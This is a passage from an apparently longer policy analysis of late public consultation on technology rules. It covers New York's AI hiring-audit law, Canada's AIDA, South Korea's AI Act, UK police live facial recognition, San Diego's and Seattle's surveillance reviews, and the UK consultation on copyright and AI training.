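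Employers have reasons not to publish their audits. The city can fine a violator up to $1,500 a day, but a published audit that shows bias could help someone bring a discrimination case costing far more. Some employers stopped using the tools, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). The number of published audits therefore understates the law's effect, though nobody knows by how much.

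The audits that did appear were often uninformative. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected the 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published one. In 53% of the audits, at least one group's impact ratio was below 0.8. An earlier count had found that 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8, and both figures can be true because one audit can contain dozens of ratios. A few audits used invented applicants with randomly generated scores, which do not show how the tool treats real people.

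The 2% exception, one of the two changes that followed the second hearing, made the audits least informative about some of the smallest groups, because auditors often used it to leave out Native Hawaiian, Pacific Islander and Native American applicants. The other change required employers to publish the number of applicants of unknown race or sex, which allowed Gerchick and colleagues to show how little some of the results meant. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' details were missing. If all these applicants had belonged to a single group, 70% of the impact ratios for which this could be calculated might really have been below 0.8. That assumption is extreme, and under a milder one the figure was 28%.

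Enforcement depended on complaints, and the complaints system worked badly. New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed it in December 2025, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the results. Auditors made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of them never reached the department. The department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same set. The department agreed to carry out most of the comptroller's recommendations.

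### Why the three laws ended differently

The late consultation that the ministry had planned for AIDA never took place, so it did not cause the bill's failure. The lack of an earlier one probably slowed the bill. The committee became the first open forum on the bill, and members had to work out which systems the law should cover while examining everything else. As a result, the bill was unfinished when the session ended.

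Ontario's experience is a reason not to put too much weight on the timing of the consultation. Its government also published a bill before asking for comments, made fewer changes than the federal minister had offered, and passed the bill in about six months. Unlike the provincial government, the federal Liberals had no majority, so critics could hold up their bill by persuading opposition members of the committee. Joining AIDA to a disputed privacy law gave critics more to argue about. With a majority, the federal government could probably have passed AIDA in its original form and consulted afterwards, despite the criticism.

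South Korea's consultation completed the law in the sense that the decree was ready when the Act took effect. The ministry could meet companies' objections without asking parliament to move the date it had fixed, whereas the EU had to amend its Act to postpone the high-risk duties. The Korean method kept the statute's duties intact, and the ministry can start imposing fines as soon as it chooses. It can just as easily extend the grace period, without a vote in which anyone has to defend the extension.

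New York's law is the weak one of the three, but I don't think the hearings were the main reason. The council had already decided that employers would post their own audits, that there would be no central register and that a biased tool could stay in use. The department's first draft then let employers avoid the law by giving a tool slightly less weight. A broader definition would have covered more employers, but many of them might have ignored the law because the hotline lost three-quarters of the test calls.

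One auditor interviewed for *Auditing Work* called New York's law the "first pancake", which always comes out badly but makes the later ones possible. Companies in South Korea also judge for themselves whether a system is high-impact, but there they can ask the ministry to confirm it. If the ministry publishes how many companies ask and what it tells them, outsiders will be able to learn something about the law's reach, as they have not been able to under New York's rules.

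## Systems deployed before the public was consulted

Employers in New York were already screening applicants with software when the city wrote its rules, and some stopped once they had to publish audits. Police forces, city governments and AI companies have also put systems into use long before anyone asked the public about them. Even if the public is consulted before a bill exists, people are commenting on something that others already depend on.

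### What changes once a system is running

According to Collingridge's dilemma, a technology is hard to change by the time its effects are clear. Part of the reason is the cost of installing and removing it. Suppose a city is considering a camera network that costs $30 million to install and $3 million a year to run, and lasts ten years. The network would cost an average of $6 million a year, so the council should buy it only if its benefit to residents, minus the harm to their privacy, is worth more than that. Once the cameras are installed, the council can't recover the $30 million. If removing them would cost $5 million, they are worth keeping as long as that net benefit is above $2.5 million a year.

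A council that values the cameras at $4 million a year would therefore refuse to buy them, but would also refuse to remove them if it already had them, without contradicting itself. Residents' argument against the cameras could succeed before the purchase and fail afterward.

Deployment also creates users who defend the system. Detectives who have solved a case with camera footage will speak up for the cameras at a hearing, whereas before the purchase only the vendor and a few enthusiastic officials would have. Late consultation can draw on evidence, however, because people can count a system's mistakes once it is in use instead of guessing how often it will make them. But the operator usually holds the records and decides which to publish.

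An operator loses little from a slow consultation if its system keeps running, but it has a reason to accept conditions if the system is switched off during the talks. The bargaining argument for legislating first uses the same reasoning.

### Ten years of police facial recognition

Live facial recognition compares the face of everyone who passes a camera with a watchlist of people the police want to find. British police first tried it in 2015. London's Metropolitan Police tested it at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016 and began using it operationally in 2020, according to South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition*. Parliament had passed no law on the subject, and the police relied on their general powers, data protection and human rights law, and their own policies.

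Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged this arrangement after South Wales Police scanned crowds he was in, once while he was shopping in 2017 and once at a protest in 2018. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour on three of his five grounds. It found that the force's policies left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. It also found that the force's data protection assessment was inadequate and that the force had not done enough to check the software for racial or sex bias. The court rejected his argument that the scanning had interfered disproportionately with his privacy.

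Police forces could fix all three faults with better documents, and South Wales Police later resumed its deployments. The judgment changed the conditions for using the technology but did not stop its use. The court did not consider whether the public wanted it, since a court has no reason to do so when reviewing a policy.

Police use of live facial recognition in England and Wales grew quickly in 2024 and 2025. Those two years account for 463 of the 613 deployments made by late September 2025, according to *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability* (Jacques, 2025). By then police had scanned 13.3 million faces, counting repeat scans of the same person.

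### A consultation alongside an expansion

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, consulted on a legal framework from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026. Its *Options assessment* (2025) described the aim as a "durable legal framework". The consultation took place before a bill was drafted, but about ten years after the first deployment.

Police did not wait for the consultation responses before running cameras in Croydon, south London, from October 2025 to March 2026, fixed to street furniture instead of the usual vans. Statewatch's *England* (2026) reports that in January, with the consultation still open, the government said it would pay for another 40 vans. The table gives figures from before or early in the consultation and from later in 2026.

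| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Vans funded by the Home Office | 10, announced in 2025 | 50, after the January 2026 announcement |
| Forces that had ever used the technology | 10, by September 2025 | At least 14, by June 2026 |
| Faces the Met scanned per month | About 290,000, in 2025 | About 425,000, from January to April 2026 |
| The Met's use of it in policing a protest | None | First in May 2026 |

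Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, argued that a government taking its own consultation seriously would have halted police use of facial recognition until the consultation ended, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. In *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use*, a group of academics led by the legal scholar Marion Oswald (Oswald, McCartney and colleagues, 2026) noted the expansion and asked the government for an assurance that it had not already decided the outcome. The civil liberties group Liberty welcomed the consultation but called it "long overdue".

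The government had a reasonable case for keeping the existing vans running, despite Carlo's demand. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) credits the technology with 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, and a pause would have meant giving up some of those. But the government didn't need to promise 40 more vans before it had read the responses. Waiting a few months would have kept open the choice of a smaller programme.

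### What the evidence from the street added

People answering in the winter of 2025 could draw on evidence from ten years of use, which did not exist in 2015. Some of that evidence supported the police. The Croydon pilot led to more than 170 arrests, and crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the same period a year earlier, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* (2026).

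These results came out after the consultation had closed. They are also weaker than they look, because crime may have fallen for other reasons and the Met had not released its full evaluation by June. The Met also reported one false alert among almost half a million faces. It is fairer to compare that with the number of alerts, most of which presumably led to the 170 or so arrests, but one mistake is still a good result. This suggests that objections based on accuracy will weaken with time, as Statewatch concedes, while objections to scanning everybody in the street will not.

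Essex police paused their use of facial recognition cameras after a study found that the cameras were significantly more likely to identify Black people than people of other ethnicities. Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, report that the data protection regulator revealed the pause. By 20 March 2026 the force had revised its policies and updated the software, and was ready to start using the cameras again, according to Big Brother Watch (2026).

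A study's measurements led the police in Essex to stop using live facial recognition briefly. The national consultation, which ran at about the same time, did not stop any system. The study had more effect because it found a specific fault that the force could repair, whereas people who objected to live facial recognition as such were asking the police to give up a tool they considered useful.

### The results and the promised bill

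The consultation drew 1,261 completed online responses and 588 by email, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), and the Home Office did not treat them as representative of the public. The Home Office also used a survey of 3,920 adults, meant to represent England and Wales, and a separate exercise with under-represented groups. This is a better mix than in most of the AI consultations described so far, because the survey reached people who would not have sent in a response.

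In its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), the Home Office promised to respond within 12 weeks of the closing date, but it took nearly 38. By then the King's Speech, which sets out the government's legislative plans, had announced that a Police Reform Bill would include a legal framework and a single regulator. The government therefore made its main decision public months before it explained what respondents had told it.

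The response came on 4 November 2026. According to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the bill will give police and other public bodies specific powers to use the technology, attach obligations to those powers, and create an independent body to enforce standards. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published the same day, said that the new body would be able to seek court injunctions and that police would have to base deployments on intelligence. It also announced £11 million to triple the number of vans.

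It is hard to tell how much of this came from the public. The Home Office had already proposed a new oversight body when it opened the consultation, so that body can't be counted as a change made in response. The scope is more likely to reflect public input, because the Home Office asked whom the framework should cover and then included public bodies beyond the police, with a separate code for businesses. Statewatch asked for a ban on most uses and didn't get one. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, said people "by and large" supported the technology but wanted safeguards, according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*. She said, for example, that she would not expect the police to use facial recognition to pursue an unpaid parking fine.

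William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, oversees police use of these technologies. He supported the plans, but his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) lists gaps in them, including how anyone will judge whether a use is necessary and proportionate, and which safeguards will be in the statute itself. On 17 November he was still waiting for the government to put the bill before Parliament. Three days later, Big Brother Watch responded to news that 100 Met officers were trying out handheld facial recognition on London's streets.

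Silkie Carlo and Shaun Thompson challenged the Met's live facial recognition policy in the High Court in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). The court had to decide whether the policy was clear and foreseeable enough to justify the interference with people's rights (Page, 2026, *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*). Its judgment of 21 April did not end the deployments, and the Met took its cameras to a protest the following month.

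So far, the late consultation has led to a promise of new conditions, but no force has had to stop using the technology as a result. If the bill passes and gives the regulator strong powers, those conditions could still be substantial. But Parliament will be setting rules for a national fleet of vans, whereas in 2015 it could have decided whether to have one.

### San Diego's streetlights

San Diego did switch its system off, at least for a while. The sequence was roughly this:

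- December 2016. The city council approved a streetlight project costing about $30 million. Officials presented it as a way to save electricity and collect data on traffic and parking. Some 3,200 of the lights had cameras.
- August 2018. Police used the footage in an investigation for the first time. Most residents learned that the police had access only in 2019.
- September 2020. Mayor Kevin Faulconer ordered the cameras off until the city had rules for them. By then police had used the footage in hundreds of investigations.
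- November 2020. The council unanimously gave initial approval to two ordinances, one requiring review of surveillance technology and the other creating a privacy advisory board.
- August 2022. After long negotiations, including with city employees' unions, the council finally adopted the surveillance ordinance.
- August 2023. The council voted 7–2 to let the police install 500 streetlight cameras, now with automatic number plate readers.
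- Early 2024. The council amended the ordinance and narrowed it.

San Diego's council formally approved the cameras in a public vote in 2016, but a resident who read the whole proposal would have thought about electricity bills and parking. The system's purpose changed after approval, when the usual opportunity to object had already passed. An ordinance that reviews only new purchases would miss such a change, so the city's law also covers new uses of existing equipment.

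Under the ordinance, the police had to write a policy on how they would use the cameras and a report on the likely effects, hold community meetings, and take the proposal to the privacy board before the council voted. The board advised against it. The police argued that the cameras would help solve violent crimes, and their best evidence was cases from 2018 to 2020, when they had run the system without permission.

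The review still cut the number of cameras by more than four-fifths, and the police had to publish written limits on access to the footage and on how long they could keep it. But plate readers, which record where cars have been, were added, so someone worried about the police tracking their movements might well have preferred the original cameras.

The three years without access are probably the clearest effect of the public protest. Deployment usually makes a system easier to keep, but during that time the police had to win a vote to get the cameras back, which they did comfortably. This suggests that switching a system off gives a city time to write rules but doesn't necessarily change the final decision, at least where politicians are worried about crime.

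The council later delayed and narrowed the law, which required the city to review the tools it already had as well as new ones. Departments turned out to have hundreds of existing tools, and the council extended their one-year deadline by three years. Officials complained that the definition of surveillance technology was so broad that it held up routine purchases and police cooperation with federal agencies, and the 2024 amendments exempted some of these. Privacy advocates saw this as the city weakening a rule as soon as it became inconvenient. Both accounts are plausible. A city that reviews tools before buying them can take them one at a time, whereas San Diego had to review years of past purchases at once.

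### Seattle's look back

Seattle's 2017 surveillance ordinance required departments to list the surveillance tools they already used. They listed more than two dozen, including number plate readers, traffic cameras and software for analysing criminal networks. For each one, the department wrote an impact report, took public comments and held meetings. A working group of community members then added its own assessment, and the council voted.

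The reviews took about five years. The council approved the tools, sometimes asking the police for further reports or clearer policies, and none appears to have been withdrawn because the council voted against it. The working group and the American Civil Liberties Union often asked for stricter limits, such as shorter storage of number plate data, but usually didn't get them. For most of the tools, late consultation recorded objections and documented what the police were already doing. This was still useful, because many residents hadn't known the tools existed.

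Departments could keep using a tool while its review was pending, so a slow review did them no harm. The council would also have had to take away equipment that officers relied on, and members who voted to do so would have risked being blamed if a crime then went unsolved.

Seattle had dropped surveillance tools before without any such procedure. In February 2013 the mayor cancelled the police department's drone programme after angry public meetings. The department had bought two drones with federal money but had not yet used them in police work. That November the department deactivated a downtown wireless network that could have tracked people's phones, shortly after the local press reported on it. The city did not pay to have the hardware taken down until several years later.

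In both cases the city had the equipment, but no officer yet depended on it. This would explain why a few weeks of protest in 2013 achieved more than five years of formal reviews later. Buying a system seems to commit a city less than using it does. The difference may also be partly due to publicity, since the drones and the wireless network attracted far more of it than, say, software that charts a suspect's contacts.

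Reviewing tools in advance hasn't always stopped them in Seattle either. In 2024 the council approved new police cameras and a centre for monitoring them in real time, although the working group had advised against it.

### Copyright and models that were already trained

AI developers had been training large models on enormous collections of text, images and music, much of it under copyright, for years before the British government asked the public in December 2024 what the law on this should be. A developer can leave a novel out of its next model, but generally has no reliable way of removing it from a finished one without retraining.

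The consultation ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025 and set out four options:

- leave the law as it was,
- strengthen copyright so that developers need a licence in every case,
- allow training on any lawfully accessible work, with few restrictions,
- allow training unless the rights holder has opted out, and make developers more open about what they use.

The government said it preferred the opt-out, and it received more than 11,500 responses. Among people who used the online questionnaire, 88% wanted licences in every case and 3% chose the opt-out. Authors, musicians and artists had campaigned hard and presumably account for many of the 88%, so the figure doesn't measure public opinion, but it does show that the government had failed to persuade the people whose rights it proposed to change.

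The dispute moved to Parliament, where the House of Lords repeatedly tried to add transparency rules to a data bill. The government resisted, and the Data (Use and Access) Act passed in June 2025 without them. But ministers had to accept a duty to publish a report on copyright and AI, with an economic assessment, within nine months. In its March 2026 report, the government said it no longer had a preferred option and would not change copyright law until it had better evidence.

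Of the late consultations covered here, the one on copyright had the most visible effect on policy, since the government gave up the option it had started with. One reason is that the objectors wanted the law to stay in place or become stricter, so doing nothing suited them, at least on paper. On facial recognition, it suited the police. Another reason is that the creative industries are large, well organised and include many famous people, advantages that passers-by in Croydon mostly lacked.

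Copyright holders gained less from the consultation than they seemed to. It stopped a change that would have made AI training in Britain easier, but no developer had to withdraw the models that prompted it. Most of the leading models had been trained outside Britain, where British copyright law doesn't govern the copying. The picture agency Getty Images faced this problem when it sued Stability AI, the company behind an image generator. Getty dropped its main claim about training during the trial, and in November 2025 the High Court held that the model was not itself an infringing copy, because it didn't store the pictures.
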